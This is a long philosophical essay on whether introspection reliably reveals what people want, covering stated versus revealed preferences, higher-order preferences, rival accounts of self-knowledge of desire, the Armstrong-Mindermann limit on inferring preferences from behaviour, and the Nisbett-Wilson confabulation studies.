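# Introspection as Evidence About One's Own Preferences, and the Regress of Preferences About Preferences

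## What it means to know what one wants

Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mental states that no one else can use to learn about them. Most people use it to find out what they want. They ask themselves, then act on the answer or tell it to someone else. Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about how strong such an answer is as evidence, and part of the disagreement is about what would make the answer correct.

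A smoker had her last cigarette four hours ago and wants another. When a friend offers her one, she says that she does not want to smoke. She also wishes that she had no craving at all. Ten minutes later she goes outside and lights a cigarette. She was sincere, but it is hard to say whether she knew what she wanted when she spoke.

### Desires, preferences and choices

A desire is the state of wanting something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) introduces it with the example of Nora, who desires tea. Nora tends to make herself a cup, feels the urge for one until she gets it, finds the thought of tea pleasant, keeps thinking about tea, and judges that tea would be a good idea.

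A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. Logicians write it X ≻ Y, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) includes asymmetry in the meaning of the symbol, so if X ≻ Y, then it is not the case that Y ≻ X. The smoker can consistently desire both to smoke and to abstain, as people often desire things they cannot have together. But she cannot, in the same ranking, put smoking above abstaining and abstaining above smoking. If both rankings seem to be hers, then "prefer" has a different meaning in each. A Taylor & Francis reference entry, also titled *Preferences*, equates preferring one state of affairs with desiring it more strongly or favouring it, but she may well desire one option more strongly and favour the other.

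Her stated preference is to abstain, but an observer would infer from her choices that she prefers to smoke, which is her revealed preference. When someone picks X from a set that also contains Y, economists count X as at least as good as Y for that person. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to a mental state, though most of his colleagues did not go that far.

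Choices do not always reveal preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dinner guest, Erna, who can take the last apple in the bowl or go without. She goes without to be polite, but would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. An observer who saw only that she left the apple would conclude that she does not care for apples. Redescribing the option as "the last apple" avoids this mistake, but requires already knowing something about how Erna understood her choice. People also have preferences that no choice could reveal, such as a preference about which prize a lottery ticket will win.

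In such cases the obvious approach is to ask the person what she wants. Her reply may count as one more piece of behaviour, like reaching for the apple, or as an introspective report, whose value depends on her access to her own mind.

### What introspection covers

There is no agreed theory of introspection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) sets out three minimal conditions. The process must aim at knowledge of mental states and not of the outside world, it must yield knowledge of one's own mind only, and the states must be present or very recently past. If the smoker sees herself in a shop window patting her pockets and concludes that she wants a cigarette, she is not introspecting, since her friend could have worked it out in the same way. She also can't introspect how she will feel tomorrow, only what she feels now when she thinks about tomorrow, which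 may be a poor guide to how she will feel.

Naive introspection here means accepting one's first answer to "what do I want?" without checking it against other evidence. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, instead used the phrase for judgements about current conscious experience, such as how much of the visual field is clear at one moment, and argued that people get even these badly wrong. In one example, his wife remarks that he seems angry about the dishes. He looks inward, sincerely, and finds no anger, but later concedes that she read his face better than he read himself. He treated hidden desires and the bases of decisions as separate topics, on which many psychologists already doubted the layperson. His conclusions about vision and emotion therefore do not settle how well people know their preferences, but they remove one reason for confidence, the idea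 that whatever goes on in one's own mind must be plain to see.

The smoker's wish to be rid of her craving differs in kind from the craving. A first-order preference ranks ordinary options, such as smoking and abstaining. A second-order preference, which some writers call a meta-preference, is a preference about which preferences to have or act on. "Higher-order" covers every level from the second up. Lecture notes from Pomona College trace the idea to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 defined a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire and based a theory of persons on this concept.

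Ordinary speech blurs the distinction between first-order and second-order preferences. "I don't want to smoke" may mean that the speaker ranks abstaining above smoking, or it may mean "I don't want to want this", which is a second-order preference expressed in first-order words. A listener cannot tell which from the sentence alone, and the speaker may not always be able to tell either.

It is also unclear what having the second-order preference amounts to. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a talk about how a machine might learn what people want, Steiner lists three things that "she wants to quit" could mean: that she would take a pill to stop smoking if offered one, that she has certain emotions and ways of talking, or that, if she were training a superhuman AI, she would try to change its code so that it didn't treat smoking as one of her real preferences. Steiner finds that these share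 a pattern but no essence. That seems right, but it is awkward, because someone could complain about her craving every day for years and still turn down the pill.

### Four standards for a correct report

A thermometer reading is accurate if it matches the temperature, but it is harder to say what the smoker's report must match. The difficulty is easy to miss in Nora's case because she reaches for the tea, thinks well of it, enjoys it, and would not change her mind on learning more. In the smoker's case these conflict, and there are at least four things her report could be meant to match.

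One standard is what she chooses. By that standard she was wrong, since she said she did not want to smoke and then smoked. It fits the most widely held theory of desire, according to which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. It is also very practical, because other people can observe choices. Its weakness is that a disposition to act can arise without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who does not want to double-fault but believes that serving in a certain way will make him do so, and who becomes so nervous at the thought that he serves in just that way.

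If the report instead has to match what she judges good, then she was right, because she thinks it better not to smoke and thought so even while she was lighting up. Some philosophers hold that desiring a thing consists in believing it good, or in its appearing good. Rats are a problem for this view because they seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to have views about goodness. There is also a practical problem for testing introspection, since the main evidence about what a person judges good is what she says she judges good, and so the check relies on the same faculty as the report.

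Whether the cigarette satisfies her can only be found out later. If it calms her and she enjoys it, but she lies awake at midnight annoyed with herself, her report looks false at a quarter past nine and true at twelve. Anyone who uses this standard has to decide when to check, and whether to check for pleasure or for the absence of regret. A related, pleasure-based theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so and displeasure in its seeming not to be. But she has that disposition now, and a cigarette can disappoint someone who wanted it very much.

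The remaining standard is what she would want with more knowledge and reflection. In a well-known version from 1989, Richard Arneson defined a person's ideally considered preferences as those she would have if she deliberated thoroughly and calmly, with full information and no errors in reasoning. By this standard, the smoker was probably right to say that she did not want to smoke, but a smoker who learned that she had a month to live might think it over carefully and prefer the cigarette. This standard is the hardest of the four to apply because nobody can observe the informed, calm version of a person. Philosophers who work on idealised values still disagree about how to specify it.

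The standards can disagree because of ignorance as well as conflict of the smoker's kind. In the blog post *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), someone is tempted to eat a plastic apple that he thinks is real. Intuitively, he desires to eat it. But if a desire is supposed to be something whose fulfilment is good for the person who has it, he does not. The post concludes that the answer depends on what one wants a theory of desire for. The choice of a standard of accuracy likewise depends on its purpose. A shop owner ordering stock needs to know what people will choose, whereas a doctor who asks a patient what she wants usually needs to know something else.

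Economists have often used one ranking for both purposes. In the model set out in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, an agent chooses according to her preference ranking, and economists concerned with welfare aim to help her move up that same ranking. This is harmless in Nora's case, but it implies that the way to help the smoker is to hand her cigarettes. Fumagalli, in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes a more guarded position, that people's preferences reliably indicate what is good for them provided they are good judges of it. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, goes further and argues that "preference" has two senses, one closely connected with choice and the other with welfare. If he is right, some disputes over whether people know their own preferences are disputes over which sense of the word is meant.

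The standards also differ in how well they test introspection. If introspection reveals only present states, a person who wrongly expects to enjoy a cigarette has made a bad forecast but may not have misread her own mind. Similarly, under the informed standard, she may accurately report a preference that more knowledge would change. If her report fails either standard, that is a reason not to rely on it in planning her life, but it is weaker evidence that she cannot tell what she wants at the moment.

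A person may also have no preference to report. Someone asked whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct may have no ranking of the two. If she answers anyway, there is no prior preference for her answer to get right or wrong. Some psychologists think this is common even with everyday options, and that people often construct a preference when asked for one, influenced by how the question is put.

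### What she wants, how much, and why

Suppose the friend presses the smoker, and she says that she did not want the cigarette, that the craving was mild, and that she went outside only because her colleagues were going. The first claim is about what she wanted, the second about how strongly she wanted it, and the third about what caused her to go outside. She could be right about any one of them and wrong about the others.

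Wanting something is a different state from believing that one wants it, and Frankfurt insisted that people can be wrong about what they want. According to a list of his quoted in Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, a person may want to do something without being aware of it, and even while believing that he does not want to do it.

It is unclear whether a desire's strength can be given a number, and what that number would measure. On the usual account, one desire is stronger than another if, other things being equal, the agent is disposed to act on it when she believes she can satisfy only one of them. But a parent may be readier to act for her child's welfare when wide awake than when half asleep, and it would be odd to say that she wants it less when she is half asleep. *Dimensions of Desire Strength* treats the question of what strength is as prior to the question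 of how people judge it. This is sensible, because one cannot tell whether a judgement is correct without knowing what it is about.

Decision theorists get at strength indirectly, through choices between gambles. Nora ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water. The ranking leaves open whether coffee is nearly as good as tea or barely better than water. Now offer her either coffee for certain or a coin toss between tea and water. If she weighs outcomes by their probabilities and prefers the toss, then

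½u(tea) + ½u(water) > u(coffee),

where u stands for how much she values each drink. Rearranged, this gives u(tea) − u(coffee) > u(coffee) − u(water): the step from coffee up to tea is the larger one. With enough such comparisons one can recover all the distances, up to a choice of zero and unit, without asking Nora how strongly she feels about anything. The method depends on her choices being consistent, which is a good deal to ask of a person with a craving.

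Psychologists have been most successful in attacking people's reports of causes. In the 1970s Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had chosen a pair of stockings partly because of its position and who denied, when asked, that position had influenced them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people lack access to the processes behind their attitudes and behaviour, but thought that people could know the attitudes themselves with "near certainty". A shopper can be wrong about why she prefers the stockings on the right and still prefer them. Nisbett was more sceptical in a book he wrote with Lee Ross a few years later.

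So evidence that people misreport the causes of their choices is not automatically evidence that they misreport what they want. It can be, if people infer what they want from what they believe caused their choices. If the smoker wrongly decides that she smokes only for the company, and infers that she does not really want cigarettes, her mistake about the cause leads her to a mistake about the desire. How often people learn what they want this way, and how often they know it more directly, is an empirical question that the stocking study does not answer.

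### Three questions

Given the distinctions above, there will be no single figure for how reliably people report what they want. An experiment that compares reports with choices tests something different from one that measures satisfaction a week later, and a result about people's explanations needs further argument to show anything about their wants.

If a person's first answers about what she wants are unreliable, her preferences about her preferences might correct them. The smoker's wish to have no craving seems to express her judgment of it, and many people would give the wish more weight than the craving. But she knows about the wish by introspection too, and since it is also a preference, one can ask whether she prefers to have it. The second question is whether higher-order preferences can correct first-order ones, or whether each correction requires another.

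The third concerns what part intuition must play in reasoning about what to want, and when one should set it aside. Philosophers call a judgement an intuition when it seems true to someone who has not consciously inferred it. Unlike introspection, which is about one's own mind, an intuition can be about anything, for example that the man with the plastic apple wants to eat it, or that the smoker's wish to quit counts for more than her craving. People rely on such intuitions when they choose among the four standards and when they decide which level of preference should take priority.

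## Philosophical arguments about how people know their own desires

How much to trust a person's report of what she wants depends partly on how she arrived at it. Suppose a host offers Nora beer or wine, and after thinking for a second she says she wants the wine. Philosophers have proposed several procedures she might have followed to reach that answer. Each is prone to different mistakes, so an experimenter who knew which one people use would know what mistakes to look for.

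### Looking at the drinks

On one family of accounts, Nora learns what she wants by thinking about the drinks rather than about herself. The idea comes from a remark about belief by the philosopher Gareth Evans, in a book published in 1982 after his death. Evans observed that someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the same facts as she would if asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this method transparent, because the person looks through her state of mind to whatever it is about. Alex Byrne turned the remark into a rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as: if P, believe that you believe that P. He compares it with the rule that if the doorbell rings, believe that there is someone at the door. The doorbell rule can produce false beliefs, but a person who follows Byrne's rule will almost always be right about what she believes,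 even when P is false, because to apply the rule she must already have judged that P.

The rule needs changing for desire, because people can want something to be true when it isn't. Byrne replaces truth with desirability, and Roche (2023) defends the resulting procedure in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*. Nora considers the beer and the wine, judges that having the wine would be desirable, and concludes that she wants it. "Desirable" here refers to qualities of the option, such as being pleasant or excellent, so she can judge the wine without thinking about her own mind. If the wine turns out to be corked, she misjudged it but was still right that she wanted it. Her host cannot use the method on her behalf, because his opinion of the wine is poor evidence of what she wants. Jordi Fernández has defended a similar account, except that in his version the judgement of value causes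 the belief about the desire without an inference. Both accounts require only that Nora can evaluate drinks and has the concept of wanting, not that she has an inner sense.

Ashwell, in *Knowing Our Desires*, objects that people can value something without wanting it, or want something without valuing it, and that they know when this has happened. Lying on the couch, she judges that exercise is valuable but knows that she does not want to exercise. She can also know that she wants another drink while judging that it would be a bad idea. Suppose Nora has an early start and thinks the beer is the better choice because it is weaker. She may still know that she wants the wine, but if she followed Byrne's rule, she would say that she wanted the beer.

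Byrne answers the case of the extra drink by saying that the judgement of value can be very modest. The drink need only have something good about it, as singing in the shower does. Ashwell replies that this makes the exercise case worse, because almost anything has something good about it. Burning her family photographs would keep her warm on a cold night, but she has no desire to burn them. Fernández instead adds another way of knowing about desires that go against one's values, which amounts to admitting that the original procedure does not cover them.

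Roche takes the judgement to be about the option all things considered, which accounts for the photographs example. It also explains why he does not want to learn the tuba, although he loves music and knows a great teacher, because he is short of time, prefers string instruments and has a bad back. He adds that the judgement can be specific. Someone who disapproves of fatty food in general may think it desirable tonight, when a restaurant has brought back her favourite dish for one evening. He suspects that conflicts between value and desire get attention because they are unusual, while philosophers have no reason to discuss ordinary cases, such as a woman who does not want mayonnaise on her sandwich and does not think it would be desirable there.

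But if the judgement is all things considered, the extra drink is harder to explain. Roche gives his own example of Sinclair, a smoker who has decided that he urgently needs to quit. Sinclair keeps checking his watch, glances at the purse where a colleague keeps her cigarettes, and says "cigarette" when he means to say "coffee". Roche suggests that Sinclair may have an urge rather than a desire. If that explanation fails, Roche's alternative is that Sinclair has so much other evidence of wanting a cigarette that he never applies the transparent method, or applies it and then overrules the result. Byrne treats a similar case in the same way. He is miserable on his sofa and knows that a bike ride would cheer him up, but he does not conclude that he wants one, because he already knows that he intends to stay where he is.

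These replies save the method but imply that people have another source of knowledge about their desires. If people set the method aside when it would mislead them, they depend on that other source in exactly the cases that started the dispute. Roche concedes that he has not proved that desires and value judgements agree often enough for the method to be reliable. His everyday examples are plausible, but nobody has measured how typical they are. If people do use the method, they are likely to err by claiming to want what they think is worth wanting.

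Ashwell's own proposal is that people learn what they want from how things appear to them. On this "projective" account, a chocolate cake looks tasty in much the way that it looks brown. Her doctor, her friends and the *New York Times* have convinced Ashwell that exercise is valuable, but from the couch it does not look attractive. An extra drink does, even though she has good reason to distrust that appearance. What people believe on a dentist's word, or remember about a hobby that no longer appeals to them, does not count as such an appearance. Nora would learn that she wants the wine by noticing that it looks inviting, while the beer looks only sensible.

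Ashwell thinks that this fails too. Some research suggests that liking and motivation depend on different physical systems. If so, the wine could look delightful to someone who felt no inclination to reach for it. She would presumably know that she felt none, but not from how the wine looked. Also, if young children learned what they want from what seem to be plain facts about objects, they should assume that everybody wants the same things. Yet they talk about different people wanting different things from about two and a half, whereas they do not usually contrast their own beliefs with other people's until after three. Ashwell concludes that a person has to think about the drink and also keep "one eye" on herself, to notice whether she feels a push or a pull. Someone who relied only on appearances would be liable to mistake liking for wanting.

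### Making up one's mind

In Richard Moran's account, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Nora also thinks about the drinks, but she answers "Do I want the wine?" by weighing reasons and deciding whether the wine is to be desired. Lawlor (2009) points out in *Knowing What One Wants* that Moran does not require people to have formed all their desires by deliberating. However, to know a desire in the ordinary first-person way, Nora must see reasons for it and, in effect, form it again. A patient who takes her therapist's word that she wants revenge, but sees no reason for it, may be right about herself. On Moran's account, she knows her desire only as another person might.

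On this view Nora cannot misread an existing desire for wine, because she is deciding what she wants rather than detecting it. She can still fail to decide, or she can settle on the beer, sincerely say so, and go on wanting the wine. The view also implies that asking people what they want should sometimes change what they want.

Webber (2016) argues in *Knowing One's Own Desires* that such decisions fail to determine what people want too often for the account to work as it stands. People who judge that it would be good to cycle to work still want to drive. Moran himself allows that someone can want to do something because it is trivial and disgusting, and can acknowledge that desire as their own. So Nora must be asking whether the wine is attractive to her, not whether it is good, and to answer that she has to compare its taste and strength with what she already wants. She therefore needs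 to know some of her desires before she can begin to deliberate.

If a person learned about her own desires by watching her behaviour, anyone else who had watched her could deliberate for her. Behaviour can also be interpreted in more than one way. In Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, Daniel sets out to drown his cats in the Seine to prove that he is not sentimental, but at the water's edge he finds that he cannot do it. He had considered his own conduct and missed how much he wanted to keep looking after them.

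Webber takes his alternative from Sartre, who held that desires show up in how the world seems. To someone who wants to get to work on time, an alarm clock sounds like a demand to get out of bed. On this view, Nora would find out what she wants by shifting her attention from the wine to how it strikes her. The view is close to the projective account but less vulnerable to the objection about liking, because a demand is already a call to act. Ashwell considers a version in which objects seem to exert a magnetic pull, and holds that people have to look inward to tell whether they feel pulled. Webber thinks Nora can keep her attention on the glass, and it is hard to see what observation would settle the disagreement.

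### Inferring the desire from inner evidence

Lawlor's account is about desires that take effort to discover, so a choice between drinks is almost too easy an example. Her main example is Katherine, who is standing by her sleeping son's crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head. She is not sure whether they are a suggestion, a question or an answer. Over the following weeks she catches herself lingering on the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms, and when an acquaintance reveals that she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries saying to herself that she wants another child, to see whether she resists the idea. If she notices that every child she imagines is just like her son, she may decide that what she really wants is to have him all over again.

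Katherine is engaged in what Lawlor calls causal self-interpretation when she asks what keeps making her think of babies and infers that wanting one is the best explanation. She could be wrong, but certain signs typically indicate that she is right. The desire should explain why these scenes occupy her, and once she has acknowledged it, her imaginings should change, so that she starts to feel anticipation and wonder how to manage having a baby. Relief is weaker evidence, because some people find not knowing so uncomfortable that they cling to their first answer and try to live by it.

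Nora can follow the same procedure in a second or two. She imagines a mouthful of each drink and notices that she lingers over the wine. Then she imagines her host saying that the wine has run out, and feels slightly disappointed. She infers that she wants wine. If she is mistaken, she has probably named the wrong cause. Perhaps the wine appealed to her because she associates it with a holiday, and she wants to be back there. Such errors matter because Nisbett and Wilson found that people were poor at identifying what had caused their choices. Lawlor's account makes it natural to worry that people are equally bad at explaining their own daydreams, though Nisbett and Wilson's work does not show this. Her account also implies that people will do worse when they settle on an answer too quickly, especially about large decisions.

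Philosophers disagree about whether this is introspection. Roche says it is not, because the person infers her desire from evidence, even if she introspected that evidence. Silins, in *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, says it is. His example is someone who imagines not getting a birthday call, realises she would be disappointed, and concludes that she is hoping for one. Nobody else could reach the conclusion in that way, because nobody else has her starting point. Silins is right if introspection is a way of learning about one's own mind that other people cannot use.

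### Reading one's own mind as one reads other people's

Peter Carruthers (2011) goes further and argues that people have no special access to any of their beliefs or desires. He thinks they identify them with the same mindreading ability they use on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he makes an exception for inner speech and visual imagery, which he thinks people can introspect. On this view, Nora works out what she wants the way she would for a friend. She finds the word "wine" running through her head, notices that she has been looking at the bottle and remembers that she had wine last time. She can interpret this evidence so quickly that she takes the result for direct knowledge. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who holds a related view, compares this with a chess master who seems simply to see that a move is strong.

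Carruthers's and Lawlor's views are hard to distinguish in Katherine's case. They differ over easy cases, since Lawlor finds it plausible that people know without inference that they want a cool drink or want a headache to stop. If Carruthers is right, someone given misleading evidence about herself should sincerely misread her own desires as readily as an intelligent observer would. Comparing people with observers who see the same choices is therefore a good way to look for privileged knowledge, but it is not a complete test of his view. He allows that people can also use their inner speech as evidence, and that alone might explain why a person did better than the observers.

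Silins discusses a possible example involving hunger, a 2005 experiment by Brian Wansink and colleagues in which some participants ate soup from bowls that secretly refilled. These participants ate 73% more than those with ordinary bowls but reported similar levels of hunger and fullness. Silins thinks they probably judged how full they felt by looking at the bowl, as anyone else at the table could have done, although the sight of a full bowl might instead have made them feel hungrier. The study only weakly supports either reading because Wansink's research practices later came under heavy criticism.

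Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (2003) proposed instead that a simple monitoring mechanism copies the content of a desire and attaches the words "I desire that". They argued that autistic people do poorly on tests of understanding other minds but describe their own mental states well in autobiographies, while people with schizophrenia show the opposite pattern. If so, understanding other minds and knowing one's own are separate abilities, which would be unexpected on Carruthers's view, though the evidence is still disputed. Alvin Goldman objected that such a simple mechanism could not distinguish a desire from a belief or detect how strong a desire was. If Nora relied on a mechanism of this kind, a malfunction could make her wrong about her desire even if she had no misleading evidence.

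### Whether Schwitzgebel's doubts extend to desire

Schwitzgebel's case against naive introspection was about conscious experience, and whether it applies to desire depends on which procedure people use. If Nora evaluates the drinks as Byrne describes, she never reports an experience, so a tendency to misjudge experiences need not affect her answer. His examples don't undermine Moran's account either, because on that account she is making up her mind. But if she relies on a felt pull, as Ashwell proposes, or on a flicker of disappointment, as Lawlor does, her answer is only as reliable as her judgement of that feeling. Schwitzgebel looked for his own anger and failed to find it, and Katherine could fail to find her envy. Carruthers's view allows a different kind of error, because people interpreting themselves can be wrong about what an image or a phrase in their heads means even when they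 have noticed it correctly.

In a 2008 paper, Schwitzgebel counted introspection as unreliable if it often gives wrong answers or often gives none. Silins objects that a source can be trustworthy even if it rarely gives an answer, just as a neighbour who hardly ever speaks can be worth believing when he does. Much uncertainty about desire seems to involve having no answer. Someone who cannot say for months whether she wants another child has not misreported anything, and if she finally reaches an answer, it may be correct.

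Schwitzgebel has since argued that people introspect through a mixture of processes that varies with the occasion, rather than through a single faculty. That seems likely for desire too. Nora might recognise thirst at once, decide between two similar wines on the spot, and need a month of daydreaming to find out whether she wants to move house. This would weaken any general verdict on introspection, favourable or not, because each process would need its own test.

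### Replacing introspection with behaviour

Since all these procedures can fail, an observer might prefer to ignore what people say and rely on their revealed preferences. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to do this formally, by writing programs that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a limit on such inference in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018.

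An agent can be described by a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the agent wants by giving a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns those wants into actions, and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. Together they produce a policy π, a complete list of what the agent would do in every situation, so that p(R) = π. Nora's policy, for example, might include taking the wine whenever someone offers her wine and another drink. An observer sees only π and has to recover both p and R.

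| Explanation | Reward for wine | Reward for beer | How Nora chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants wine and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Wine |
| She wants to avoid wine and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Wine |
| She has no goal | 0 | 0 | Takes wine whatever the rewards | Wine |

Observing more of Nora's choices will not show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same choices in every situation. In fact, any reward function is compatible with any policy, since it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy. Without knowing which reward function is Nora's, a helper also risks serving her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem showing that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function on which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the greatest possible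 shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help rule out the ones on which Nora avoids wine or has no goal, even though these seem perverse. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits all of Nora's choices must contain enough information to reproduce them, so it cannot be much shorter than a bare description of those choices. Each explanation in the table adds only a few instructions to that description, such as "take the action with the highest reward", so all of them are close to the minimum length.

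The same reasoning applies to a more realistic account of Nora, in which she likes wine but sometimes picks up the wrong glass. Reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner treat each reward as its opposite hardly lengthens the program, and her behaviour stays the same because the two changes cancel out. The table's first explanation cannot replace the realistic one because, applied to all her behaviour, it would treat every slip as something she wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that a realistic account is probably more complex than any in the table, since it must specify how strong each human bias is and when it operates.

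The result depends on strong assumptions. The observer knows the whole policy but nothing about how it is produced, and any planner is allowed, however odd. The argument about simplicity also requires a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language that expressed the true account of Nora in a single character, but they would have to know the true account already to choose that language.

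To get an answer, the observer has to restrict the planner or the rewards in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann call these restrictions normative assumptions, because observed behaviour could never establish them. If the observer assumes that Nora usually takes what she values more, with occasional random errors, he can rule out that she is trying to avoid wine. This assumption works badly when errors are systematic, as they are for someone who always gives in to temptation and regrets it. Some researchers therefore build in particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. Brain data might also distinguish agents who behave identically, but someone would still have to say which brain processes counted as wanting.

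People often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions of this kind. So it is still possible to learn about preferences from behaviour despite the theorem, but behaviour alone cannot replace introspection. In discussing the theorem, the blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two scientific theories that make all the same predictions are equally useful for prediction. But a host who wants to please Nora needs to know which explanation of her behaviour is right, because on one he should pour the wine and on another he should hide the bottle.

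The host could ask Nora what she wants, but her answer is also behaviour, and a planner that makes her drink wine she does not want could equally make her say that she wants it. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values vary with trivial things such as the order of the questions. If the host takes her word for it, he is assuming that she is usually right about what she wants. What she drinks can support that assumption only if he also assumes something about how well her choices match what she wants.

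## Experiments that check people's explanations of their choices

The assumption that people usually know what they want is hard to test directly, but experimenters can test the narrower assumption that people know why they chose as they did, because they can sometimes find out the cause without asking. They can expose a random half of a group to some influence and see whether that half chooses differently, or they can vary the features of the options over many choices and calculate how much each feature affected the choices. Studies using the first method persuaded many psychologists that people largely make up their reasons after the fact, but a recent set of studies using the second found that people often know a good deal about how they chose.

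### Stockings, detergent and a teacher's accent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described two studies of shoppers who thought they were answering a consumer survey. In one, 378 people compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each shopper said which item was of the best quality and why. Shoppers favoured whatever lay furthest to the right, and they chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes. They guessed that shoppers tend to look along the whole row before choosing, which favours whatever they see last.

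In another study, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some of which the experimenters had chosen to make particular answers more likely later. A student who had learned "ocean–moon" should be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the average frequency of the target answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the words, about a third of the students said the words had probably had an effect.

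The experimenters also showed students an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him answer questions warmly, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful of his pupils. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the warm version found these traits attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students in both groups denied that their feelings about the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who disliked him said instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. But both groups heard the same accent, so it cannot explain why one group liked him less than the other.

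These explanations appear to be confabulations, meaning that people gave them sincerely but did not base them on knowledge of the cause.

### What outsiders guessed

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by consulting a theory about what usually makes people choose things. The shopper knows that good material is a reason to buy stockings, so she says she liked the material. An outsider could apply the same theory, so one test, the observer control, compares people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders who know the circumstances but cannot introspect on the choice. If people have private knowledge of the cause, they should explain the choice more accurately than the outsiders.

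One experiment used a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. The experimenters gave 152 students different versions, some of which left out a graphic description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the emotional impact. Students whose version had left it out then read it separately and predicted what effect it would have had. Their predictions very closely matched the mistaken reports of those who had read the full version.

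In *The limits of introspection*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Scott Alexander (2011) summarises the same comparison for the word pairs. Outsiders guessed which pairs would change people's answers. Their guesses were unrelated to the pairs' real effects but agreed closely with what the participants believed had influenced them. Alexander concludes that participants and outsiders were probably both guessing. He also suggests that people work out their own goals and preferences with the same machinery they use to work out other people's, which is close to Carruthers's view. In a reply to a reader, he doubts that there are any "true preferences" to discover. If he eats dinner at six every day, he can say that he prefers to eat at six, but he thinks it would be false to say that a stable preference causes this.

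The experiments do not support such a broad conclusion, since a shopper who is wrong about why she prefers a pair of stockings may still know that she prefers it. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, makes the related argument that sceptical interpretations of the study fail to identify what introspection is properly about.

Agreement with outsiders is also hard to interpret when both sides are right. If Nora takes an umbrella because it is raining, she and a stranger will give the same explanation, even if she knows her reason directly and the stranger is guessing. The comparison can show that people lack private knowledge only when the plausible cause is not the real one. People did badly in those cases, but that doesn't show how they know their reasons when the obvious explanation is true.

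### Objections to the early experiments

Readers of Alexander's essay raised two objections that apply to the research as well as to his summary. One reader looked up a 1966 experiment in which Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people electric shocks of increasing strength. Some participants first took a dummy pill that they were led to believe would cause palpitations and trembling. They tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for what they felt. In interviews afterwards, only three of the twelve said they had thought of the pill this way. The reader found none of these interviews in the 1966 paper. Nisbett and Wilson had taken them from unpublished data and gave too little detail for anyone to check the reasoning.

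Other parts of Nisbett and Wilson's case were also hard to check. They wrote to earlier experimenters to ask how far people's reports had matched their behaviour, and only three replied that they still had the data. Two well-known psychologists told them by letter what participants used to say when questioned. Alexander told a reader that he had taken nearly all his examples from this one review, and that as far as he knew later research had confirmed it. But Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, knew of no experimental programme that continued the review's work, though they called it perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies. They had begun testing explanations themselves by secretly swapping what people had chosen.

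The same reader also objected that an effect on a group need not be an effect on everyone in it. The pill might have affected only three of the twelve people, and those three might have noticed. That is unlikely here, because if the other nine took the normal amount of current, the three would have had to take thirteen times that amount to bring the average up to four times normal.

The objection is much stronger against the word-pair study. If the pairs raised the share of students who said "Tide" from 10% to 20%, then about half of those who said it would have said it anyway. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may have been the right explanation. Even students with perfect introspection would have cited the words only about half the time, and the observed rate of a third is not so far below that. To account for this, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence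 on each target answer by an estimate of how many the pair had influenced. The result should be near 100% if people know what affected them, but it ranged from 0 to 244%. The groups were small, however. With 81 students and an average effect of ten percentage points, a typical pair influenced eight students at most, so a few mistakes could change the ratio enormously.

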